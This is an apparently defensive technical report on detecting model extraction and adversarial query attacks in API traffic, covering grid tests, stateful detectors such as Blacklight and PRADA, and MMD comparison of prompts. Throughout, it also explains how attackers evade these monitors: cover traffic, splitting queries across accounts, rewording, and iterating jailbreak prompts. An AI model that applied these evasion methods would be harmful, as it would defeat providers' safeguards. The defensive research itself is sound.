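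The provider measures how evenly a feature's values are spaced by sorting the distinct values, finding the gaps between neighbours, and dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. Incomes of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 thousand have equal gaps, so the result is 0. Incomes of 3, 11, 38, 42, 71 and 95 thousand have gaps of 8, 27, 4, 29 and 24, which give 0.56. The result is close to 1 for a large number of random values.

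Ordinary rounding also produces even gaps. Ages in whole years are one apart, so the provider should look for gaps wider than the usual rounding, such as ages of 20, 30, 40 and 50 with nothing in between. In some grids, each value is a fixed multiple of the one before (1, 10, 100, 1,000), so the gaps are even only after taking logarithms.

The test misses an attacker who is mapping a tree, because halving an interval leaves uneven gaps, but the order of the queries reveals the halving. To find the threshold at 40 in the earlier example, the attacker sends 100, 50, 25, 37.5, 43.75 and 40.625, in steps of 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125. A long run of halved steps rarely happens by accident, but it could still be innocent. A mortgage adviser's software might search the same way for the smallest deposit that gets a client approved.

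**Features changed between successive requests.** When a program uses nested loops to work through a grid of six features with ten levels each, the last feature changes with every request, the one before it with every tenth, and so on. On average, 1.11 features change between requests, whereas two unrelated loan applicants would differ in nearly all six.

Shuffling the list before sending it, or sending many requests in parallel, defeats this test. The provider can avoid this problem by storing six hashes for each request, each computed with a different feature left out. If two different requests share a hash, they differ only in the feature it omits. On a full grid with ten levels per feature, every request has 54 such neighbours, nine for each feature, regardless of the order in which the requests arrive.

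### Computing grid fill

For text, the provider first finds the templates and then takes four steps:

1. Group the requests that share a template.
2. List the different values that appear in each slot.
3. Multiply the lengths of the lists to get the number of possible combinations.
4. Count the different combinations in the log and divide by that number.

Suppose B's prompt puts the customer's tier and language before the ticket text, and a given text always comes with the same tier and language. For C, which evaluates a model legitimately, the slots are the prompt and the settings.

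| Account | Values in each slot | Possible combinations | Combinations seen | Grid fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 topics, 50 personas, 40 tasks | 40,000 | 39,600 | 0.99 |
| B | 3 tiers, 10 languages, 38,000 texts | 1,140,000 | 38,000 | 0.033 |
| C | 1,000 prompts, 8 settings | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1.0 |

Grid fill is the first measure to separate A from B, but it also gives C, which has done nothing wrong, the highest score of the three.

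A template with only one slot always has a fill of 1.0, because every value seen is also a combination seen. If B's prompt contained only the instruction and the ticket, B would appear to have a perfect grid. A template that appears only once in the log also has a fill of 1.0, and this is true of many of software developer D's 300 templates. A provider therefore needs to set a minimum grid size, for instance at least two slots with several values each and at least 1,000 possible combinations.

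An operator can lower the fill by adding a serial number to each prompt. This would give A a fourth slot with 40,000 values and reduce its fill from 0.99 to 0.000025. The provider can counter this by recomputing the fill with each slot left out in turn. Leaving out the serial number brings A back to 0.99.

Leaving out slots changes B's score too. Without the ticket text, B has 3 × 10 = 30 possible combinations, and a day's traffic will probably contain all of them, which would give a fill of 1.0. The two accounts still differ in the size of the grid and the number of visits to each combination. B visits each of its 30 about 1,300 times a day on average, while A visits nearly all of its 40,000 exactly once.

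### Looking for missing repeats

An absence of repeated inputs is evidence that a program is working through a list, because people and programs that choose inputs independently sometimes choose the same one twice.

To know how many repeats to expect, the provider counts pairs. If an account makes n random draws from N equally likely combinations, there are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs of requests, and each pair matches with a chance of 1 in N. The expected number of repeated pairs is therefore

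n(n − 1) ÷ 2N

That is about 2 for 400 draws from A's 40,000 combinations and about 20,000 for 40,000 draws, because a hundred times as many requests form ten thousand times as many pairs.

The table assumes, as before, that A and B send each repeated input exactly twice.

| Account | Repeated pairs expected from random draws | Repeated pairs seen |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 400 |
| B | 700 | 2,000 |
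| C (prompt and settings together) | 4,000 | 0 |

A has 2% of the repeats expected if inputs were chosen independently and all were equally likely. B has almost three times the expected number, which is typical of real data. Repeats are fewest when all inputs are equally likely, and real customers prefer some inputs to others, so independent choices should produce at least the expected number.

The test works only with many requests. A random sampler expected to produce 2 repeated pairs will produce none about 13% of the time, so 400 requests without a repeat are weak evidence. To reduce the chance of a false alarm to one in 1,000, the expected number of repeated pairs has to be about 7. That takes about 750 requests with 40,000 combinations and about 3,700 with a million, since the number of requests needed grows only with the square root of the grid's size. After 750 requests A has filled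 less than 2% of its grid, so missing repeats can reveal a systematic walk long before grid fill does.

Splitting the work over many accounts keeps each one below that number, so the provider has to pool linked accounts first. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) describes the software that such campaigns use to choose a key for each request. Most of the designs send each request on one key, so the pooled log still has almost no repeats. One exception is *hedging*, where the program sends every request on two keys and keeps the first answer. Every input then appears twice in the pooled log, so the provider has to count two identical requests made at nearly the same moment as one.

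An operator could also add repeats deliberately, but a convincing imitation would waste more than a third of the requests on prompts already sent. By the distinct-count formula, 40,000 random draws would cover only about 25,000 of A's combinations.

Honest customers also avoid repeats. A shop that translates each product description once into each language and saves the results never needs to send the same query twice. Like grid fill, the test detects that a customer is working through a list, but not why.

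### Where the tests break

An operator doesn't need all 40,000 combinations. With 4,000 random draws, A would have a grid fill of about 0.1 and about 200 repeated pairs, as chance predicts, so it would pass both tests.

**Partial designs.** Statisticians who plan experiments often avoid the full grid by choosing a subset in which every value of one factor appears with every value of each other factor. A could do this with 2,000 prompts, one for each pair of persona and task, rotating through the topics, which would give a fill of only 0.05.

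Computing the fill for two slots at a time detects both designs. In the partial design, every pair of slots has a fill of 1.0. In the random one, the fill is about 0.86 for persona and task and at least 0.98 for the other two pairs. For B, tier and language have a fill of 1.0, but language and text have only 0.1. This check is weaker when the lists are longer, because an operator with thousands of topics and thousands of personas leaves most topic-persona pairs unused.

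**Free-text slots.** If A replaced its 20 topics with a different passage from the web in each prompt, it would look like B. Its fill would fall to 0.0005, leaving only the smaller grid of 50 personas and 40 tasks. A company that sorts documents by department and type could easily have a grid of that size. Grid tests therefore help little against an operator who extracts a model's skill at summarising or analysing documents.

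If another model rewords each prompt, the provider finds thousands of templates instead of one, even though the prompts still combine the same topics, personas and tasks. A provider could use a small language model to extract these from a sample of requests and compute the grid fill from them. Each request examined this way costs money, and if the model gives the same persona two different labels, the grid looks larger and emptier than it is.

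Rewording may also make the stolen answers less useful. Khilar reports an earlier experiment that trained a small model on 3,000 questions and answers from each of several simulated campaigns. Training on maths problems from a public dataset raised its score on a maths test by 10.4 percentage points, compared with 4.4 points for problems that a model had rewritten in the voice of ordinary users. The experiment covered one subject and one very small model, so the effect may differ in a large company's training run.

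### Legitimate grids

Many ordinary tasks require a customer to vary inputs in order.

| Task | What forms the grid | What may distinguish it from extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Test questions × models or settings | The questions may be public, and the set is usually small |
| Parameter sweep (account C) | Prompts × settings | The variation is in the parameters field |
| Regression test | Fixed prompts × versions of the customer's software | The same prompts return after every change |
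| Explanation of a decision | Features present or absent | All queries surround one real input |
| Pricing table | Types of customer × products | The customer may publish the resulting rates |

Explanation tools are the hardest to distinguish from abuse by method. Two common ones are LIME and SHAP. To explain a decision, LIME sends the model many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the answers, producing a small copy of the original model that is valid near that input. SHAP estimates how much each feature contributed by comparing the model's outputs with different sets of features present. The exact calculation for 10 features takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so a bank that explained 100 loan decisions a day this way would send over 100,000 queries, all of them on small, complete grids. With many features, SHAP samples the combinations instead.

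The same grid of queries can come from a model's owner or from someone trying to copy the model. An insurer filling in a pricing table might call its own rating model for every combination of 60 ages, 100 districts and 5 levels of cover, which makes 30,000 queries. A competitor trying to work out the insurer's rates could send the same 30,000 queries. Lowd and Meek end their paper by asking when an adversary could reverse engineer a function such as car insurance rates.

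Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, built a detector for groups of accounts whose questions have unusually similar subjects. Legitimate groups that ran GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems, from 3 or 10 accounts triggered the detector in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. The figure doesn't carry over directly to grid fill, because the detector measures subjects rather than slots and the background traffic came from a consumer chatbot, but it does suggest that a provider should expect benchmarks among its false alarms.

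Exempting known benchmarks would not solve the problem, because some of the simulated distillation campaigns in the same experiments also took their prompts from public datasets, including GSM8K. Parameter sweeps are not safe to exempt either, since an operator who collects several answers to each prompt for training can produce the same log.

### What researchers have measured

Literature searches found no study that measured how well a grid test works on production traffic. The true and false positive rates of grid fill, the spacing tests and the missing-repeats test are therefore unknown, at least outside the model providers. Providers may already run such tests, but Khilar notes that their detection methods are not public.

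*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) describes the closest published method, a monitor for machine learning as a service (MLaaS) that tracks how much of a model a customer could reconstruct from the answers so far. Its measures include the information the customer has gained and the share of the input space that the queries cover. The monitor can also compute both for a group of users who may be working together. The researchers tested it on random queries and a path-finding attack that they ran themselves, not on real customer traffic.

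Coverage has an advantage over grid fill because it also rises when an attacker sends random points. But *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) suggests, without testing it, that an informed attacker could stay below the alarm threshold by choosing less informative inputs and covering only part of the space. For language models, the equivalent would be copying one narrow skill.

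*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) similarly concludes that query-pattern detectors such as PRADA are highly effective against large numbers of structured queries but are likely to falter against attackers who imitate ordinary use.

Elastic's commercial rule *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* counts calls to one model within a short window on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, but doesn't check how the queries are structured. The rule targets early signs of *membership inference*, an attack that tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Elastic warns that a fixed count catches only high-rate probing and misses probing that is slow or spread over several credentials.

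## Finding clusters of near-identical queries

Grid tests don't work on account E, which searches for a picture that an image classifier will mislabel, because its images have no template or slots. Its exact distinct ratio of 1.0 doesn't reveal the search either.

E has to send near-copies because a label alone gives so little information. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes two common ways to search when the API returns only labels. In the NES attack, the attacker makes many copies of the current picture, adds random noise to each, sends them, and counts how many get the intended wrong label. The attacker then uses that share in place of the probability, which the API withholds, to choose the next change. With the standard settings, one step takes 200 queries. The Boundary attack starts from a picture that already has the intended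 label and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping only those that leave the label unchanged.

In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) ran eight such attacks against a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On average, consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary images.

### Account E's clusters

A provider can measure this by joining any two images whose distance is below a threshold and counting the connected groups, or clusters, as it did with linked accounts. The *cluster ratio* is the number of clusters divided by the number of requests.

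Suppose E works in 40 rounds. In each round it sends 500 altered copies of its current picture, then uses the answers to choose the next picture. Copies from the same round are at most 1 unit apart, and the pictures of successive rounds are about 5 units apart.

| Two images belong together if | Clusters | Cluster ratio |
|---|---|---|
| They match byte for byte | 20,000 | 1.0 |
| Their distance is below 2 | 40 | 0.002 |
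| Their distance is below 10 | 1 | 0.00005 |

The result depends so much on the threshold that a provider can only compare ratios computed with the same threshold. Legitimate use can also produce a low ratio. A fixed security camera that sends a still every five seconds produces 17,280 images a day. If they all fall into one cluster, the camera's ratio is 0.00006, far below E's 0.002.

Counting clusters exactly requires comparing about 200 million pairs for E alone, and the result comes after the search has ended. The two detectors below instead compare each new query with earlier ones as it arrives. Researchers call these detectors *stateful* because they keep a history of queries. PRADA, an earlier stateful detector, used this history to detect model copying.

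### Measuring distance within one account

Chen and colleagues' detector handles each new image in three steps:

1. A neural network called a similarity encoder turns the image into 256 numbers. Its training teaches it to place rotated, shifted or brightened versions of one picture close together and different pictures far apart.
2. The detector finds the 50 nearest images among the account's earlier queries and computes their mean distance from the new one.
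3. If the mean is below a threshold, the detector flags the query and clears the account's history. The provider can then ban the account.

Averaging over 50 neighbours avoids flagging customers who send a few similar pictures. Suppose unrelated images are 10 units apart, near-copies are 1 unit apart, and the threshold is 4. If a customer has already sent five photographs of the same dog, the sixth has a mean distance of (5 × 1 + 45 × 10) ÷ 50 = 9.1. The mean doesn't fall below 4 until the history contains 34 near-copies.

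The researchers tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training set if all of it were sent as queries. Using more neighbours allows a higher threshold, which forces an attacker to spread the queries further apart, but the gain levels off at about 50 neighbours. More neighbours also delay detection, because the detector can't flag anything until it has that many earlier queries.

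The Boundary attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections. The NES attack needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Those counts are about as high as possible, because, as *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out, this detector can fire at most once every 51 queries. For the Boundary attack, that limit is 14,720 ÷ 51, or just under 289. On E's traffic, the detector could fire at most 392 times.

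Both attacks still succeeded every time, but the defence makes them harder to carry out. An attacker who loses an account at each detection needs hundreds of accounts to produce one fooling image. The encoder helps most when the attacker disguises the queries. Against the best disguise that Chen and colleagues found, the detector fired 97 times per successful attack with the encoder, compared with 12 times when it measured plain pixel differences.

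Storage is cheap. A customer who sent 1,800 images a minute, Google's limit for its image service at the time, would fill 5.5 gigabytes in 100 hours, which would cost the provider at most $0.14 a month to store.

False alarms are a bigger problem. The 0.1% rate is a design target on a research dataset, and Chen and colleagues say a provider may need a lower one. At that rate, a legitimate customer who sends 40,000 unrelated images a day would trigger about 40 flags and could lose their account over any one of them.

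The detector also checks only one account at a time. If E's operator sends 50 images from each of 400 accounts, the detector never fires. Pooling queries from all the accounts would fix that, but the detector compares each new query with every stored one. With a million images in the pool, Li and colleagues measured a delay of 12 seconds per query.

### Matching fingerprints across all accounts

Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to search the whole stream of traffic quickly, whoever sent the queries. It works in five steps:

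1. It *quantises* the image, which means rounding its pixel values to a few levels. With a step of 50, values of 110 and 113 both become 2. Blacklight first shifts each value by a secret random amount so that attackers can't work out where the levels begin.
2. It lays the rows of pixels end to end and slides a window of 20 values along them, one position at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which give 3,053 overlapping windows.
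3. It hashes each window.
4. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
5. It looks for an earlier fingerprint, from any account, that shares more than 25 of those hashes. If it finds one, it rejects the query.

The fingerprint uses the same principle as MinHash. Similar images share most of their windows, so most of their highest hashes are the same. Moving one value to another level changes at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so three such changes alter about one hash in the fingerprint on average.

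Indexing the hashes keeps search time almost constant as the database grows. With a million stored queries, Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds for a small image, while the classifier took 50.

The table compares the two detectors. The first detector's figure of 52 to 54 queries comes from tests by Li and colleagues.

| | Per-account detector (2019) | Blacklight (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compares each query with | The same account's earlier queries | All accounts' queries since the last reset |
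| Stores per image | 256 numbers, about 0.5 kilobytes | 50 hashes, 1.6 kilobytes |
| Threshold | Mean distance to the 50 nearest images | More than 25 of 50 hashes shared with one image |
| Attacks detected | Both attacks, hundreds or thousands of times each | All runs of eight attacks on four image tasks |
| False positive rate | 0.1% of training images, by design | Below 0.1% on the four test datasets |
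| Average queries before detection | 52 to 54 | 2 to 8 for seven attacks, 18 to 42 for Boundary |

Blacklight flagged more than 96% of the queries in seven of the attacks. For the Boundary attack, it flagged 95% on ImageNet but only 64% on the three tasks with smaller images. Rejecting the flagged queries was enough to stop every attack from succeeding within 100,000 queries. A provider therefore doesn't need to ban accounts, and a customer whose query is wrongly flagged loses only the answer to that query.

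Early detection also helps against attacks that use too few queries to trigger a volume limit. Li and colleagues thinned their attack sequences to as few as 50 queries, and Blacklight still detected all runs of four attacks and 89% of the runs of the Boundary attack.

The provider has to clear the database regularly, for example every day or two, so an attacker could stop after each rejection and wait for the next reset. With daily resets, the fastest attack would take about three years that way.

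Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on naturally similar pictures, using 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 subjects, such as "daisy" and "teapot". Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37% of the photographs on average and 1.01% for the worst subject. It also wrongly flagged 1.74% of more than half a million video frames of celebrities. An ordinary image-matching hash flagged over 10% of the photographs and 67% of the frames, because it is designed to recognise pictures even after heavy editing.

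Real traffic could produce more false alarms than the researchers found, because they first removed exact duplicates, about 1,000 per subject on Flickr. Unrelated customers may well send the same popular picture. A provider could leave exact repeats out of the comparison, since an attacker learns nothing by repeating a query if the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input.

### Results since 2022

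Newer detectors improve on parts of both designs. *AdvQDet* (2024) adapts CLIP, a widely used image model, as its similarity encoder. Across seven attacks and five datasets, it detected 97% of attacks on average within three queries and 99% within five. *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) looks for patterns in how the attacker changes one query to make the next, instead of in the queries themselves.

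Attackers who adapt to these detectors have since evaded several of them. Ali, Azad and colleagues confirmed this in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2026), but found that randomly cropping and resizing the images reduced the attacks' success by up to 26.5%.

A looser threshold catches more disguised queries but also flags more legitimate customers. When Li and colleagues lowered Blacklight's threshold from 25 shared hashes to 15, it detected more of the attacks that make larger, more visible changes, but its false positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose from zero to 0.74%. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) establishes formal limits on this trade-off, including upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of such detectors.

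Lee and colleagues reduce false alarms by adding a second check. Once their system has found at least 15 similar images, it looks at the probability the classifier gave each one of belonging to the first image's class. This probability drifts in an attack, because each query depends on earlier answers, but it should vary without a trend among stills from a camera. The system raises an alarm only if a standard statistical test finds that the probabilities are correlated over time. The provider can run this check even if the API returns only labels, because the classifier still computes the probabilities.

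They compared their system with Blacklight on 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills, with attack queries mixed in. The rates are averages over five attacks.

| Detector | True positive rate, CIFAR-10 | False positive rate, CIFAR-10 | True positive rate, ImageNet | False positive rate, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
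| Similarity plus drift | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills. But Blacklight flagged 42% of the legitimate queries, and the stills made up only 29% of them, so it must also have flagged hundreds of ordinary ImageNet pictures. Li and colleagues had found a false alarm rate of 0.37% on a million ImageNet pictures. The two rates differ too much for a provider to rely on either without testing its own traffic.

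In a separate test, the second check raised no false alarms on 300 legitimate sequences of 50 images, a third of which were successive camera stills. It needed an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, more than Blacklight needed in Li and colleagues' tests. It could still mistake a camera's images of a gradual change, such as nightfall, for an attack.

### What carries over to language models

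The nearest equivalent for a language model is a *jailbreak* search, in which someone rewrites a refused request until the model answers it. If they change only a few words each time, the log contains a cluster much like one of E's.

Stateful detection has worked in tests on text classifiers. To apply Blacklight to film reviews, Li and colleagues replaced each word with its embedding, then quantised and hashed the result as before. Blacklight detected three attacks after two queries on average, with a false positive rate of 0.49%. *Proactive Detection of Query-based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems* reports a detection rate of over 99.9% for another detector that looks for suspiciously similar sequences of text. Neither test measured error rates on conversations with a chatbot.

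Jailbreak detectors could also use a history of queries. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) and *SoK* (2025) describe methods such as analysing a prompt's text, the model's output probabilities and its internal activity, but these methods assess one prompt at a time. A prompt that looks acceptable alone is more suspicious if the model has already refused 199 versions of the same request.

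Similarity is harder to define for text than for images. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while two versions of the same request may share no wording. Hashed windows miss reworded requests. Embeddings can find them, but they also match questions that need different answers, as the cache experiment by Zou and colleagues showed.

Ordinary users may also rephrase a prompt three or four times when they dislike the answer or when the model refuses a harmless question. Blacklight's rule needs only one earlier match, so it would flag them at the second attempt. Chen and colleagues' average over 50 neighbours suits this traffic better because a handful of similar prompts hardly changes it.

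Coding agents cause more false matches because they resend the whole conversation at every step. Suppose an agent sends 50,000 tokens, then resends them with 500 new tokens at the end. About 99% of the windows in the second request also appear in the first, so the two fingerprints would share 49 or 50 of their 50 hashes. With a threshold of half the hashes, Blacklight would flag almost every step that adds less text than the conversation already contains. It would also tend to flag account B, the ticket sorter, whenever the fixed instruction is longer than the ticket.

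Comparing only the newest message removes most of these matches. However, an agent that runs the same tests after every edit may still send back nearly the same error report dozens of times. Refusals can help distinguish this agent from a jailbreak search, because the model normally answers the agent but refuses most versions of a jailbreak prompt. A provider could count only near-duplicates of refused requests, pooled across linked accounts. That count would still include requests from companies that test a product's safety before release, since they deliberately send many versions of requests the model should refuse.

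## Comparing a stretch of traffic with normal traffic

Template ratios, grid fill and cluster counts each measure a pattern that the provider anticipated. A provider can instead collect reference traffic from its ordinary customers and test whether a new window of requests could plausibly have come from the same source. This test doesn't require the provider to know how an attacker chooses queries.

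Researchers developed this approach on image classifiers and have recently applied it to language models.

### Distances that should follow a bell curve

The detector in *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) compares the distances between an account's own queries with the distribution expected from honest queries, not with other customers' traffic. Distances between random points in a box almost follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the researchers expected an honest customer's images to behave much like random points. An attacker who makes new images by altering old ones in steps of a fixed size produces many nearly equal distances, which form a spike in the distribution.

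The detector works in four steps:

1. For each new image, it finds the closest earlier image from the same account that the classifier put in the same class, and records the distance.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that are over three standard deviations from their mean.
3. It computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes.
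4. It raises an alarm if the statistic is below a threshold.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA with a threshold of 0.96 detected all three attacks the researchers tried and raised no false alarms. Two of the attacks began with 100 natural images and then switched to altered ones, and it detected them 20 and 30 queries after the switch.

Road signs were harder for PRADA. With a threshold of 0.87, it raised no false alarms but missed one of four attacks, because that attack's large steps happened to resemble the distances between natural images. A threshold of 0.94 caught all four but also raised many false alarms on a simulated car that photographed each sign repeatedly as it approached. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA perhaps can't be deployed reliably in every setting.

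They also estimated that an attacker could evade PRADA by adding 3 to 10 dummy queries for each useful one, which would fill in the missing parts of the bell curve and keep the attacker above the threshold. That is a lower bound, because they chose suitable distances without producing images to match them, and adding random noise to images did not work. An attacker can also defeat PRADA, which examines one account at a time, by splitting the queries among enough accounts.

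An attacker who sends only natural photographs doesn't need dummy queries to evade PRADA. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that PRADA is suited to detecting attacks that mix original and synthetic images, because the two groups lie at different distances. Photographs from a single source may not show that difference.

SEAT (2021) counts the pairs of similar queries in an account, a simpler sign than the bell curve, and uses a trained similarity encoder to find them. According to Liu and colleagues, SEAT raised false alarms on fewer than 0.05% of benign accounts in its developers' tests, and attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

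### Comparing queries with the training data

A provider that trained its own image classifier can use the training images as a sample of the images it expects to receive. In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) built VarDetect, which compares each account's last 100 images with the classifier's training images.

VarDetect reduces every image to 32 numbers with an *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to summarise an image and rebuild it from the summary. The researchers also mixed copies of the training images with random noise and trained the network to give these copies very different summaries from the originals. The provider therefore needs no examples of real attacks. VarDetect raises an alarm when an account's summaries differ too much from those of the training images.

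Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on pictures of clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. They simulated two kinds of honest customer. One sent images from the classes the classifier was trained on, and the other sent similar images from outside the training set, such as traffic signs it did not include. Of the three attackers, one sent random synthetic images, one sent slightly altered real images, and one sent unrelated photographs. A threshold of 0.25 was enough to admit the first kind of customer. At 0.5, VarDetect admitted both kinds and still detected all three attackers, though the attacker sending unrelated photographs was the hardest to detect.

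FDINet, whose test for colluding accounts was described earlier, also looks for attacks by a single account. A separate model uses each query's distances from typical training images to flag queries that look like part of an attack. Yao and colleagues report that, on a German traffic-sign dataset, it raised an alarm after 50 queries with an average confidence of 96.08%, which is not a true positive rate.

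These two detectors suit a classifier with a narrow task, such as recognizing road signs, where photographs of dogs would be suspicious. But customers may ask a general language model about anything, and its training data is a poor guide to what they will send. Past customer requests are a better reference.

### Measuring the difference between two sets of prompts

Liu and colleagues apply the idea to prompts. They turn each request into an embedding, then compare the embeddings in a window with those in an equal-sized batch of reference traffic. They measure the difference using the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which VarDetect also uses.

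MMD needs a way to score the similarity of two requests. For embeddings a and b, Liu and colleagues use

k(a, b) = exp(−(distance between a and b)² ÷ 2σ²)

The score for two requests is 1 if their embeddings are identical, 0.61 if they are σ apart, and 0.01 if they are 3σ apart. The method computes this score with σ set to half, one, two and four times the median distance between reference requests, then averages the four scores so that the result doesn't depend on a single choice of σ.

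If the x's are reference requests and the y's are requests in the window, the squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The first average covers all pairs of different requests in the reference batch, the second covers all such pairs in the window, and the third covers all pairs with one request from each. If both sets come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero, or sometimes slightly negative by chance.

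Suppose that half of the reference traffic is about history and half about software, and that k is 0.9 for two requests on the same subject and 0.1 for two on different subjects. Two random reference requests share a subject half the time, so their average similarity is 0.5. For a large ordinary window, the other two averages are also 0.5:

MMD² = 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0

If an operator is copying only the model's knowledge of history, the requests in the window all resemble one another, while their average similarity to the reference traffic stays at 0.5:

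MMD² = 0.5 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.4

The provider still has to decide how large a discrepancy is suspicious. Liu and colleagues draw 1,000 pairs of batches from the reference traffic, compute MMD² for each pair, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of the results don't exceed. They use no attack data to set the threshold. To score a new window, they compare it with 20 reference batches and average the results.

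A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of normal windows, but the measured rate was 0.3%. This is probably because the threshold comes from single comparisons, while the score is an average of 20 and therefore varies less. When Liu and colleagues used one reference batch instead of 20, the false positive rate was 5.3%, close to the expected 5%. With five batches, the rate was again 0.3%, and scoring a window took about 0.2 seconds.

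### Results on prompts

The experiment used 14 pairs of query sets, each with one set of attack queries and one of normal queries. One pair compared generated medical questions with medicine-related conversations from WildChat. Another compared questions wrapped in an extraction template with the same kind of question without one. In the other 12 pairs, an attacker used text derived from Wikipedia to copy a model for a task such as judging film reviews or answering questions, and the normal queries came from that task's public dataset.

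For each pair, the researchers set aside a fifth of the normal queries to measure false alarms. They then tested 50 normal windows, 50 pure attack windows, and 50 windows at each of four mixtures of the two. Each window contained 1,500 queries. They ran everything three times with different random draws.

The researchers adapted six other methods, including PRADA, SEAT and CAP, to the same embeddings and windows. CAP, a 2026 defence, normally alters a model's answers when a client's queries cover too wide a range, but they used only its measure of coverage. *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far each request is from the centre of the reference traffic, allowing for the traffic's usual spread in each direction.

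| Method | What it measures in a window | False positive rate | Detection, 5% attack | Detection, 10% attack | Detection, all attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Difference from reference batches | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the centre of normal traffic | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| SEAT | Share of similar pairs | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
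| DATE | How unusual each text looks to a trained model | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 99.3% |
| Pseudo-class energy | Distance from clusters of normal requests | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| CAP | Coverage of the embedding space | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | Distances between nearest neighbours | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

MMD had by far the fewest false positives, and only Mahalanobis distance at the 5% mixture detected more. That comparison favors Mahalanobis distance, because any method detects more if it is allowed more false positives. When Liu and colleagues loosened MMD's threshold to the 90th percentile on five of the pairs, its detection rate at the 5% mixture rose from 74.4% to 83.6%, and its false positive rate rose from zero to 1.6%.

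PRADA's average covers widely varying results. It detected every pure attack window for some pairs and none for one of the film-review pairs. The researchers also tried PRADA in its original form on streams of prompts. It raised alarms on 51.6% of normal users and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms did not help distinguish the two groups.

Another test shows why a provider has to look at whole windows of queries. When Liu and colleagues used DATE to score single queries, a random attack query was rated more unusual than a random normal one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. With Mahalanobis distance, the figure was 70.1%.

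MMD's detection rate also varied widely around its average, depending on the traffic. With 5% attack traffic, it detected every window of template-wrapped questions, 47% of the windows with medical questions, and only 4% in two of the pairs with Wikipedia text. In those two pairs, the normal queries were questions of the kind found in SQuAD and BoolQ, two public question-answering datasets. With 10% attack traffic, MMD still missed 39% and 49% of the windows in those pairs. Detection also varied with the embedding model. With 5% attack traffic, the average rate ranged from 52.0% to 72.1% across the five models tested.

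### Cover traffic and larger windows

Cover traffic lowers MMD² more than proportionally. If a share ρ of the window is attack traffic and the rest is normal, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for pure attack traffic, so halving the attack share cuts it to a quarter.

The example with history questions shows why. If a tenth of the window comes from the attacker, 55% of the requests in it are about history instead of 50%. Two random requests from the window share a subject 50.5% of the time, so their average similarity rises only from 0.5 to 0.504. The table lists the invented scores next to the detection rates Liu and colleagues measured on their 14 pairs.

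| Attack share of the window | MMD² in the history example | Measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 100% |
| 25% | 0.025 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.004 | 93.7% |
| 5% | 0.001 | 59.0% |

To dilute account A's 40,000 daily requests to 5% of its traffic, the operator would have to send another 760,000 ordinary requests a day. Buying that many would be very expensive, but a reseller could mix the 40,000 with ordinary requests that its customers pay for.

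Attackers thought of cover queries before language models became popular targets. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) tested a defence for decision trees against an attacker who sent up to 40 random cover queries for each useful one. The paper found the defence effective overall but called it only a first step, and noted that an attacker with some of the training data could use that data for cover queries.

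A provider can recover some of the lost signal by using larger windows, because chance differences between two samples shrink as the samples grow. On five representative pairs, Liu and colleagues found that increasing the window from 100 to 1,500 queries raised the detection rate from 1.2% to 74.4% at the 5% mixture, and from 4.8% to 93.6% at the 10% mixture. The false positive rate stayed between zero and 1.2%.

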